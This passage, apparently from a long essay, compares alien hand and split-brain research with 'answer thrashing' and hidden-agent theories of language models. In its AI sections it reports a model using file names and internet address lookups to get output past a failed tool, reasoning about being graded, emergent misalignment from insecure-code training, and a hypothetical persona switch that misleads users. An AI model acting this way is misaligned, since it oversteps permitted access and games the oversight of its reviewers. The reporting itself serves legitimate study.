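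*Dr. Strangelove demystified* (2021), a retrospective study of 18 people who had callosotomies for epilepsy, describes the longest-lasting conflicts. Three of the patients developed a left hand that permanently opposed the right, though they learned ways to compensate. All three were naturally left-handed, and two had been retrained to write with the right hand. Before surgery, doctors used a drug to put each hemisphere briefly to sleep and found that, unusually, both handled language, the left more than the right. One of the three had only the front part of the corpus callosum cut, so permanent conflict does not require a complete cut.

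Of the surgical patients, these are the best candidates for having a second agent, because their right hemisphere controlled the preferred hand and had some language. But *Dr. Strangelove demystified* explains the conflict without one. In most people, the hemisphere dominant for language also controls the preferred hand. In these patients it did not, so the operation disconnected the preferred hand from the language-dominant hemisphere. On this explanation, the patients lost both deliberate control of the hand and the normal inhibition of opposing movements. Mark adds that the right hemisphere's language doesn't seem to have helped it bring the hand under control.

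Language in the right hemisphere would also allow a more direct test. Experimenters could wait until the left hand undid something, flash "Did you mean to?" on the left side of a screen, and let that hand point to "yes" or "no". The answer might be invented, as split-brain patients' explanations sometimes are. But if the left hand also pointed correctly to what it was about to do, while the patient said aloud that they had no idea, it would be hard to argue that only a routine was running.

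Schechter holds that at least four well-studied split-brain patients, and probably a fifth, each contain two thinkers, but that this does not seem to be true of a patient known as N.G. Split-brain patients had different operations and different brain injuries beforehand, so an average across them may not describe any of them.

### Why the fighting usually stops

In *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), twelve researchers who disagree about the number of agents, including Schechter, Bayne and Pinto, describe what might keep a split-brain patient's behaviour coordinated. They suggest that the hemispheres communicate badly just after surgery, when an alien hand may appear, and that patients later learn to use whatever channels remain.

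Some of these channels are nerve pathways that the damage has spared, which after a stroke may include part of the corpus callosum itself. *Alien hand syndrome following corpus callosum infarction* (Gao, 2016) describes a 56-year-old woman whose right hand took off the clothes her left hand was putting on. She recovered quickly, and Gao thinks the undamaged part of her corpus callosum took over. Gao also cites a suggestion that the condition may become permanent when a stroke destroys the front two thirds of the corpus callosum. The patient in *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* is hard to reconcile with any simple rule of this kind. Her stroke affected about two thirds of the corpus callosum as well as the left frontal lobe, yet both the conflict and the grasping disappeared within three months.

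During those months, a relative told her aloud what to do next whenever her left hand interfered, and the conflict did not return as the prompts became rarer. The training may have helped, but the swelling in her brain shrank over the same period, and nobody can separate the two effects in one patient. She recovered even though a later scan still showed damage in the frontal lobe and the middle of the corpus callosum.

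Surgical cases suggest that a few surviving fibres of the corpus callosum can largely preserve communication between the hemispheres. The psychologist Michael Miller tested a new group of patients in Germany and found strong signs of disconnection after complete callosotomy. According to the title of his talk in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society programme, there was no such syndrome after a nearly complete one. *Partial section of the corpus callosum* describes a 30-year-old woman whose surgeons cut the back half of the tract to reach a malformed blood vessel. Her symptoms of disconnection disappeared over eight months.

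Even a complete cut leaves the deeper parts of the brain joined. De Haan and colleagues describe a patient who had lost all the major connections between the hemispheres, yet in at least two pairs of regions, activity on the two sides still rose and fell together to a normal degree. Schechter identifies this patient as N.G., the same person who seems not to contain two thinkers. We would expect this if some patients keep enough of a connection to remain a single thinker, but one patient is not enough to establish that they do.

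Another possibility is that each hemisphere learns to use the arm on its own side. Both hemispheres help control the upper part of each arm, but not the lower part. The speaking hemisphere might therefore be able to pull the left arm away from a shirt, even if it could not direct the fingers on a button. De Haan and colleagues caution that nobody has shown one hemisphere alone can purposefully control the hand on its own side.

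The hemispheres may also cue each other through behaviour. MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit on the left side of a split-brain patient's vision. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the digit was higher or lower, until he said the right one. In everyday life the cues could be subtler, such as a small movement of the eyes or face. De Haan and colleagues point out that the patient may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the pointing helped one agent to find a word.

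These explanations have different implications for the number of agents. If surviving pathways carried beliefs and wishes directly from one hemisphere to the other, two agents would start to become one again. Cueing would leave two separate agents that cooperate better. Better control of the left arm might only mean that the speaking hemisphere controls it more often. Someone who never believed in a second agent can accept all three as ways the brain regains control over unwanted movements.

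Experimenters could distinguish cueing from the other explanations by blocking it. Years after surgery, they could give a patient an unfamiliar two-handed task, hide the left hand from view and leave no time for signals. The conflict should return if cueing was preventing it, but the hands should still cooperate if a surviving pathway was coordinating them.

De Haan and colleagues propose a way to look for separate decisions even in patients whose hands no longer fight. A patient would choose freely among four options and imagine something specific to the chosen one, while a scanner recorded the imagery in each hemisphere. Two agents should often choose differently, but because they would share a past and its preferences, they might also agree quite often by chance. Suppose each hemisphere picks the same favourite option 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the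 time. Two independent choosers would then agree on 52 per cent of trials (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), while a single chooser would agree on nearly all of them. Disagreement on almost half the trials would be far better evidence of two agents than a struggle between the hands.

### What shared control of the body would unify

Schechter's *Action unity of consciousness* (2025) discusses what the fading means. It starts from two failures that first led people to think split-brain consciousness might be double. Patients failed to respond to things on the left by speaking or using the right hand, and they had difficulty comparing things on the left with things on the right. According to the University of Maryland's summary of the paper, one of these failures tends to become rarer and milder with time. This is presumably the first, because Schechter had already noted, in a discussion of *Self-Consciousness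 and “Split” Brains*, that a complete inability to respond in these ways is confined to the very early period after surgery. The difficulty with comparison seems to last.

Some neuroscientists, including Pinto, infer from the recovered responses that consciousness was never divided. One reason to take the responses seriously is that they don't seem to be guesses. In research presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, whether patients responded with either hand or by speaking made no difference, even when they were highly confident.

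Schechter replies that unity based on shared control of movement would be quite unlike the familiar kinds. If you see a red light and hear a horn, the two experiences are unified in the familiar sense because they are parts of one experience, or because you can use both in the same piece of reasoning. Shared control of movement provides much less. A split-brain patient might be able to report each of the words "key" and "ring" with either hand and still be unable to pick out the key ring.

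Schechter proposes a new relation that might hold between experiences after surgery because the control of movement remains integrated, and then considers whether this relation is a genuine unity of consciousness. Two couriers who share a van are in a similar position. Each can drive it anywhere, and an onlooker sees one van making deliveries, but neither courier knows the other's addresses.

Such a relation would explain how a patient could act smoothly for years without having a single set of intentions. Schechter thinks the hemispheres share control of movement mainly below the level of decisions. If so, the fact that the hands stop fighting does not show that two agents have become one, or that there was only ever one.

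The claim about levels is the weak point. De Haan and colleagues write that response selection, as well as movement control, appears to remain unified under certain conditions. Selecting a response is much closer to deciding than coordinating muscles is. If a single process selects between speaking and pointing, whichever hemisphere received the word, the patient looks less like two agents sharing a body and more like one agent with divided perception.

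The division in perception is also incomplete. De Haan and colleagues note that some patients can compare pictures across the midline, and that split-brain patients can accurately judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. They can also detect apparent motion between dots on opposite sides. A lasting failure to match pictures is therefore evidence of a partial division, and it does not show how much the hemispheres share when they decide what to do.

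### Whether grasping and conflict need different answers

Grasping and conflict between the hands tend to follow different patterns of damage. Gao compared 31 earlier cases of alien hand after callosal strokes, some of which also appear in Cardile and colleagues' review. The hands opposed each other in six of the seven patients with callosal damage alone, and in 13 of the 24 who also had damage elsewhere. Grasping was more common in the second group, affecting 17 of the 24 compared with two of the seven. Fourteen of those 17 had damage to the inner wall of the frontal lobe.

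One of the two can also outlast the other in the same person. EB at first had a grasp reflex and used tools compulsively, which Aboitiz and colleagues attribute to temporary trouble in her left frontal lobe, caused by narrowed arteries and pressure from the bleed. These signs soon disappeared, but her wrong-hand movements were still there seven months after the bleed, with no sign of lasting frontal damage. In Cardile and colleagues' patient, whose frontal damage was permanent, the grasping lasted instead.

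This supports Mark's suggestion that there are at least two mechanisms. In the first, seeing or touching an object triggers a compulsive grasp. In the second, one hemisphere loses access to the intentions that the other puts into words and acts against them, though Mark says it remains unclear why.

The two mechanisms could both be failures of inhibition, so they need not lead to different conclusions about agency. But the evidence for this is much stronger for grasping after frontal damage than for conflict after callosal damage. Frontal damage and grasping go together across patients, and the experiments with handles, arrows and nearby objects show how a grasp can occur without anyone wanting the object. After callosal damage, the hemispheres have lost some of their usual means of coordination, but we can't tell from the lesions whether the hemisphere moving the left hand has a plan. A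 second agent remains possible in these cases, particularly in patients like the three left-handers, though their recovery can be explained without one.

Most of the stroke patients in these reviews have both kinds of damage, so the same hand may need different explanations at different moments. A woman's frontal damage is enough to explain why her left hand closes on a spoon and will not let go. But if the hand reaches past the blouse she has chosen and takes another, we cannot tell from her scan or her later recovery whether anyone chose the second blouse.

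## Conflict inside one language model: the case of answer thrashing

A brain scan shows only roughly what is happening when a hand moves against a patient's will, and nobody can replay the moment with one thing changed. Researchers can record a language model's internal activity in full and rerun the same problem as often as they like. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report by the AI company Anthropic on its tests of the model, describes a conflict that they can study this way. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer, wrote a different one, and then wrote protests about having done so.

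### How a model comes to write an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it processes all the text so far, including what it has just written, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It cannot delete a token, so if it writes "48" when its working led to "24", it can correct the mistake only in the text that follows.

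The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust these numbers to make the model better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. For a maths problem, the reward may depend on whether the final answer matches a stored label.

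Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 24 but the label is 48, and the model answers 24 in nineteen attempts out of twenty. Only the one attempt that answers 48 earns the reward, so training makes that response more common. After enough rounds, the model may tend to write 48 for this problem, even though no correct calculation gives that answer.

### The triangle problem

Something like this seems to have happened with a problem about the area of a triangle. The model reached the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24, but the model wrote 48 and put a tick beside it. It then worked out 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, stated in capital letters that the answer was 24, and wrote 48 once more. It wrote that a demon might have possessed it, and later that its fingers were to blame. Its final solution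 derived 24 correctly but put 48 in the answer box.

Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. It often occurred when the label used for the reward was wrong, as it was here. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour when people used the model for ordinary work in a pilot, and does not expect it to be common outside training.

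Two methods of looking inside the model supported this explanation. The first, an attribution graph, shows which of a model's internal features contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers identify by the text it responds to and the tokens it makes more likely. The graph traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The second, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Given the activity at one token of the problem, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

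Both methods found the number 48 in the model's processing of the question, before it had calculated anything, so a simple arithmetic slip is an unlikely cause. However, these results come from a single transcript, and an oracle's description can be wrong.

In April 2026, Anthropic revised its account of the cause in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred without a wrongly labelled answer, for example on variable names in computer code, which suggested that any memorised sequence could cause it. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of these findings, gives two examples. In one, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although its reasoning pointed to 405 or 810. In the other, it tried to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly produced "UseFieldNameByDefault".

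Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01 per cent of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6. That would put the Opus 4.6 rate at roughly one transcript in 3,000. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output. Occasionally it returned something empty instead, such as a list with no items.

### Panic and frustration

Anthropic also found emotion-related features that were active during thrashing in Opus 4.6. One represented panic and anxiety, another was related to frustration, and a third responded to people apologising for their own errors, usually slips in speech or typing.

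None of these features was specific to thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The frustration feature was also active when the model got stuck on an integral because every method only showed that the integral equals itself. That case involved no second answer, so the feature may reflect difficulty in general.

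Anthropic averaged measurements of emotion concepts in Mythos Preview over 40 episodes of thrashing. Activity linked to "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and fell back once it recovered. Activity linked to "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. These changes look like a response to the error, with no sign that anger caused it. As with the scans of alien hands, activity during an episode is not necessarily its cause.

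### A triggered routine or a second planner

The wrong answer resembles a released motor routine. Reading a familiar problem seems to have prepared "48" much as seeing a mug prepares a grasp. In both cases the response came from past practice and happened again after the speaker had objected to it. Della Sala's driver, who heads for the office on a Saturday, is a close everyday parallel, except that the driver can turn round after noticing the mistake.

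A second planner that was trying to get 48 accepted as the answer should have tried to justify it, for example by altering the working to reach 48 or by arguing that the question asked for twice the area. The published excerpts contain no argument for 48, and the final solution includes the step that refutes it. The number reappears where an answer belongs, much as EB's wrong hand kept starting the same salute while an examiner held it down.

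Mythos Preview behaved very differently when it was pursuing a goal. Anthropic gave it a simple question that required a software tool, but the tool returned no output. In 847 attempts, the model tried increasingly unusual workarounds, such as writing the output in file names and sending it out through internet address lookups. If a hand were pursuing a goal, we would look for it to find new methods like this when the usual ones failed. The model as a whole can do this, but there is no sign that the memorised 48 does.

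One objection is that the model may have remembered 48 as a fact, so that the conflict was between two beliefs. The oracle's phrase about a "standard answer" does sound more like a belief than a habit. But a student who remembers 48 from the back of the book and calculates 24 can mention the book's answer and treat it as a reason to check whether she has misread the question. In the excerpts, the model never mentions a remembered answer, and it attributes the 48 to accident and possession. By Bayne's standard, whatever produced the number was not in rational contact with the rest of the reasoning. The excerpts are only moderate evidence of this, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence it.

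The model might also have written 48 because it had learned that the grader would reward it, which would give the number a purpose. This is not far-fetched, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it unspoken. But this explanation fits the other cases poorly. A grader is unlikely to reward a wrong variable name, and the model was trying to write a different one.

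Changing the units would help to separate these explanations. An area of 24 square centimetres is 2,400 square millimetres. If researchers asked for the answer in square millimetres, a system trying to report the larger area would write 4,800. A system that had only memorised "48" might write 2,400 without trouble, or write 48 with the wrong unit. Researchers could also suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the conflict disappeared. They could run each version hundreds of times from the same starting point, which neurologists cannot do with a patient.

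### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthropic does not mention alien hand syndrome in its account of thrashing, and the comparison has limits. One is that the model has no lesion. On the disinhibition view, damage releases a movement that a healthy brain would have suppressed. In the triangle problem, training made rewarded responses more likely, as it normally does, but the label was wrong. There is also no evidence that a mechanism for suppressing memorised answers ever existed in the model and then failed.

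A later case is closer to an injury. While developing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tried out safeguards that altered the model's capabilities while it was running, to stop people using it to build competing models. Early versions of the safeguards made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and it showed apparent distress that Anthropic describes as "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing. This happened in models already in use, so outside interference with a working model can produce similar behaviour, and such failures are not limited to training. However, Anthropic does not say that the model kept writing one particular memorised answer. The first version of the safeguards to be released did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic soon replaced it with one that passes requests for help building competing models to a less capable model.

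The model also has no separate limbs, so its two answers must appear one after the other in a single stream of text, whereas two hands can pull on the same trousers at once. In this respect thrashing is less like intermanual conflict than like the behavior of Akelaitis's second patient, who kept picking up a loaf and putting it back with the same hand. Each "48" also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next token, so a mistake and the complaints about it may make the same mistake more likely.

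The words of distress are also hard to interpret. A model has no fingers, and it learned to write from text in which people swear at their typing errors and joke about demons. It is therefore likely to produce exasperated words after repeating a mistake, whether or not it feels anything. The assistant is also a persona that the model writes, so the complaint may belong to that character rather than to the model.

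The internal features do not settle this. The panic feature was sometimes active when the text expressed no distress, so it does not merely track distressed wording. But Anthropic cautions that features related to concealed emotion in other Mythos Preview responses did not obviously reflect anything beyond the literal subject of the text. Likewise, the frustration feature may be active only because the text is about repeated failure.

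Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing in interviews. One instance, a separate run of the model, said the model's computation was "being overridden by something external to its reasoning". This resembles a patient's remark that the hand has a mind of its own, but it is weaker evidence. Instances do not remember their training episodes, so this one was presumably interpreting a description of thrashing. Its interpretation is also only partly right, because the 48 came from outside the written reasoning but from the same network that worked out 24.

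### Changing one's mind is not thrashing

Later figures need care because they measure something broader than answer thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) counted responses in which a model committed to an answer and then changed its mind at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 did this less often than any other model in the comparison. Highly uncertain responses with repeated reversals were three to five times more likely to express distress.

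A model can reverse its answer many times because it does not know which one is right, whereas in the triangle problem the model had already worked out the answer. An uncertain model is more like Nishikawa's waitress, who sat for hours unable to choose a dress, than like Mrs GP, who knew that she did not want the fish bones. The count therefore does not measure how often Mythos 5.1 thrashed. Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1 per cent of that model's distress, and that the rest arose on tasks that were hard to do or hard to check. Wrong labels, if they count as broken tasks, can therefore explain very little of the distress.

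### Computational split-brain syndrome

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) describes a different failure, "computational split-brain syndrome", in which models can explain a procedure but cannot reliably carry it out. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated that 9.11 minus 9.9 was 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and got the same comparison right as a worked example.

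Zhang gives three reasons for this. A model's representation of a number blends the contexts in which the number appears, such as arithmetic and software versions. The parts of the network that have to produce new values can only approximate exact operations by matching patterns. Training a model to predict the next token does nothing to make its explanations guide its calculations, because both are just text to predict.

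This is a dissociation, meaning that one ability works while a related one fails, rather than a conflict. The model gave its wrong answer about 9.11 confidently, and nothing in the response opposed it. In answer thrashing, the model carries out the procedure correctly and then alternates between the right and wrong answers. A split-brain patient who says "ring" while his left hand points to a key shows a dissociation. He shows a conflict only if one hand starts to undo what the other does. Zhang compares the model to patients who can describe actions they cannot perform, which is closer to apraxia than to either split-brain case.

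Zhang expected the problem to persist in larger models unless their basic design changed, though the analysis covers models working without tools or written-out reasoning. Models that reason in writing have since become very good at following exact procedures. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6 per cent on problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The same model still sometimes thrashed, so a general inability to do what it can describe does not explain thrashing well.

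Even a complete separation between explaining and calculating would not create two agents. On Schechter's account, each side would need its own perceptions, beliefs and intentions, connected in reasoning. Neither the ability to explain how to compare decimals nor the ability to compare them has aims of its own.

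## Whether one AI model can contain more than one agent

A second agent in a language model would have to be something in the model that has aims. The obvious candidates are the characters the model can write as and the network that writes them. Some researchers also describe a model's behaviour as the result of smaller agents whose preferences combine.

### A character and its author

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, during pretraining because this helps it predict text. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can't continue this story well unless it represents what Linda and David each want and believe. Later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users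 mainly deal with.

Some odd results fit this account. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training made the Assistant more like the kind of person who would sabotage code. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because following that request reveals little about anyone's character. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers traced similar misbehaviour to an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting that feature.

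A model that can write both Linda and David doesn't contain two agents in the relevant sense, any more than a novelist does, because the characters' aims conflict only within the story. A second agent would have to steer what the AI system does towards goals other than the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything in a model does this, and they describe two extreme answers.

On one view, called the "masked shoggoth" after a monster from horror fiction, the network has goals of its own, perhaps very alien ones. It plays the Assistant only because this serves those goals, and in principle it could stop. This resembles Schechter's picture of a right hemisphere with intentions unknown to the speaker, except that the network also produces everything the Assistant says.

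The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, is that the network is a neutral simulator that computes what the Assistant would probably do. Any aims belong to the Assistant, and the network doesn't use it for ends of its own, just as the laws of physics don't use us.

### Evidence for and against a hidden agent

Networks trained without human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't borrowed from a character, so a hidden agent is possible. But a language model can already simulate many goal-seeking characters before reinforcement learning begins, and adapting one of them is probably easier than building a new kind of agent. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses instead of growing a second set. They expect that much more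 of this later training would give new kinds of agency more opportunity to develop.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Outside chats, trained models usually behave much as they did before they learned to be assistants. This is evidence against the idea that the network always pursues its own goals, but weaker evidence against the idea that it does so only when something it cares about is at stake.

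Another experiment did involve stakes. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message. The message said that a coin flip would decide the model's task, with heads for a question about dice and tails for planning how to poison a city's water supply, and it broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it systematically favoured the task that the Assistant prefers. Before its assistant training, the same model gave each side about 50 per cent.

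This is a problem for the strictest simulator view, because the model was writing the user's words and the Assistant's preferences have no effect on a fair coin. A believer in the shoggoth can say that the network itself has acquired these preferences. A defender of the simulator view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other text the model writes. The model may also have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Even if the first explanation is right, the Assistant shares the network's preferences, so we have little reason to count a second agent, just as we have little reason to when two hands cooperate.

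Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after assistant training, though in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of all features. Many relate to things assistants do, such as refusing requests. So this training adds something to the original predictor, but what it adds could be more detail about the Assistant.

The "router" view falls between the extremes. It holds that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks. Suppose developers reward a model for answering questions well but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as Alice, who knows about the Games and lies. Or it might usually write as Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Games come up. Bob is sincere when he says he doesn't know, so the system misleads people even though neither persona lies. The switch doesn't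 need a mind of its own to react to a mention of the Games, just as a hand doesn't need one to react to a doorknob.

### Sub-agents as probabilities

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes a mathematical way to divide a model into agents. The paper treats an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours. A hungry agent, for example, gives a high probability to outcomes in which it gets food.

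They combine such agents by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, you raise every agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight and multiply the results. You then divide by the total for all outcomes, so that the final probabilities add up to one. For two agents, this is

P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ ÷ Z,

where the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to one and Z is the total.

Suppose a model can comply with a request, ask a question about it or refuse. One sub-agent leans towards complying and the other towards refusing, and each has a weight of one half. Each option's score is therefore the square root of the product of the two sub-agents' probabilities. Complying and refusing each score √(0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.245, and asking scores √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.3. Dividing each score by their total of 0.79 gives the third row of the table.

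| | Comply | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second sub-agent | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Simple average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Neither sub-agent ranks asking first, but the pool favours it because multiplication penalises any outcome that one of them strongly disfavours. A simple average makes asking the least likely outcome. Averaging is the same as picking one sub-agent at random and letting it decide, so it doesn't produce a compromise.

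Lee and colleagues also ask whether a sub-agent is better off in the pool. They score it by the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes that occur. The first sub-agent would average about −0.90 if outcomes followed its own probabilities, but it averages about −1.33 when they follow the pool's. By this measure, pooling leaves both sub-agents worse off by about 0.43.

Both can gain if they already agree on a favourite. Suppose one gives complying, asking and refusing probabilities of 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001, and the other gives 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1. The pool is then about 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and each score rises by about 0.13. Each sub-agent's second choice gets very little probability from the other, so the pool concentrates on asking, which both favour. Lee and colleagues prove that any number of sub-agents can all gain in this way if there are at least three possible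 outcomes. With only two outcomes, two different sub-agents can never both gain. Simple averaging never benefits everyone, and some groups can't all gain from logarithmic pooling whatever their weights.

They use the same mathematics to explain why a model trained to be helpful may become easier to push into being hostile. Suppose training gives more weight to a friendly sub-agent while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same. To cancel out the change, either other friendly sub-agents must lose weight or a hostile one must gain some. This would be true of any quantities that had to balance, whether or not they represented anyone's wishes.

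The main objection to treating these components as real agents is that they can be found even in things nobody thinks contain agents, such as a coin. Lee and colleagues themselves prove that any set of probabilities, as long as none is zero, can be split into as many different sub-agents as you like. A fair coin is the equal pool of a sub-agent that gives heads a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.2. It is also the equal pool of two sub-agents that give heads 0.9 and 0.1.

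A stricter test that required every sub-agent to gain would rule out the coin, because it has only two outcomes, but a three-sector spinner could still pass. If the spinner stops on the middle sector 98 per cent of the time and on each of the others 1 per cent of the time, it has almost exactly the same probabilities as the pool in which both sub-agents gained.

Dividing behaviour like this therefore doesn't show that agents produced it. Lee and colleagues say that their components need not correspond to any persona or circuit in a real model. We can't tell from a list of probabilities for one choice whether anything has the connected beliefs, goals and intentions of an intentional agent.

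### Voices in a model's reasoning

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for several perspectives in the text that models write while working on a problem. They collected this text for 8,262 problems and had another AI model classify it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was rewriting a sentence. It suggested a phrase, objected that this added an idea missing from the original, and rejected another suggestion because it wasn't a word. Conflicts between perspectives appeared about 29 percentage points more often in the reasoning model QwQ-32B than in a comparable model without reasoning training. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a model only for accurate, correctly formatted answers, its text came to include more self-questioning and more shifts of perspective.

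They conclude that these models reason better by simulating a debate. That may be right, but one person redrafting a sentence also makes suggestions and rejects them. The voices in these examples all aim for a good answer, and each responds to what came before. They communicate through text the model has already written, much as two people might exchange letters or one person might use her own notes. So we can't tell from the text alone how many agents there are.

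In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for such voices in the internal activity of four models. They identified patterns of activity for eight roles, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier, and tracked these patterns as the models reasoned. The patterns helped predict whether the final answer would be correct, but randomly chosen patterns did about as well. The roles active inside a model only weakly matched the roles visible in its text, and in two of the four models the match was no better than a guess based on how common each role was. Herrmann and colleagues say that their term "polylogue" doesn't imply separate agents or voices.

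Another test is whether different personas can recognise their own writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) told a version of the model Llama to summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon. The model then judged, as each character and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written each summary. On average, a character put the probability that it had written its own summaries at 78 per cent, and no other character claimed them more strongly. The Assistant put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 89 per cent, but only 5 per cent for the pirate's.

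This has some bearing on Schechter's claim that the two agents in a split-brain patient can't tell themselves apart. Nobody can ask a patient's hemispheres separately which of them meant to make a movement and check their answers against a record. But recognising a style is poor evidence of being a separate agent. The pirate gave 97 per cent to the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gave only 30 per cent to the pirate's. Also, if recognition were enough, anyone could add an agent to the model by typing a sentence, since each character came from a one-line instruction.

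The Assistant has a special place among the personas. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of whether they would claim to have written a text was how much less uncertain the model was about the text when reading as that character than when reading as the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters as the baseline instead of the Assistant, and none worked as well across the distinctive characters. This suggests that the model compares "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this", which fits one main character with many variations better than many equal characters.

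### Contradiction without disagreement

An AI model can contradict itself without containing agents that disagree. In The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic researcher Josh Batson compares a model to a book that says on page 5 that pizza is the best food and on page 17 that pasta is. It would be a mistake to ask what the book really thinks, he says, because "It's a book!"

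His example is that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study on which Batson also worked, describes the second mechanism. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They had expected the model to recall the colour first and then compare it with the statement, but they found no clear evidence of this. They found that some of the model's attention heads, which carry information between words, responded when the colour suited the banana, and others responded when it didn't. When the researchers shifted the signal reaching these heads from "yellow" towards "red", the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", although the word in the question was still "yellow".

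A model built like this could name the right colour and still reject a true statement about it. We wouldn't need two agents, one who believed that bananas are yellow and another who doubted it, to explain this. The heads that check the statement still use the model's features for bananas and colours rather than a separate store of knowledge, so The Decoder overstates the experiment's result when it describes the two mechanisms as unconnected.

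Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for a stranger contradiction. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model represents the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "No" to such simple arithmetic questions. Like answer thrashing, this could be a conflict between a habit and a calculation.

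AI models have specialised parts, but the known ones differ in skill, not in aims. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, the physical world or other people's minds. For each task, they used pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to estimate which neurons (the network's units) mattered most to the answer. Tasks of the same kind shared an average of 12.9 per cent of their most important neurons, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds.

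The researchers then disrupted the neurons most important for one task and tested the models on others. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on tasks of the same kind but only 2.5 per cent on tasks of other kinds. Models with damage to the neurons for physical reasoning wrote grammatical sentences that reached wrong conclusions. Models with damage to the neurons for language made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason.

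Each of these modules is a weaker candidate for an agent than one of Schechter's hemispheres. A grammar module couldn't form a plan by itself, and an arithmetic module would have no reason to calculate anything.

But the same findings limit what Batson's argument can prove. Han and colleagues chose their four kinds of task because separate networks in the human brain support them, and people are still agents. Separate mechanisms therefore don't show that a model has no agent in it. It matters more whether the system combines their outputs when it decides what to do.

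### Tests that no patient could take

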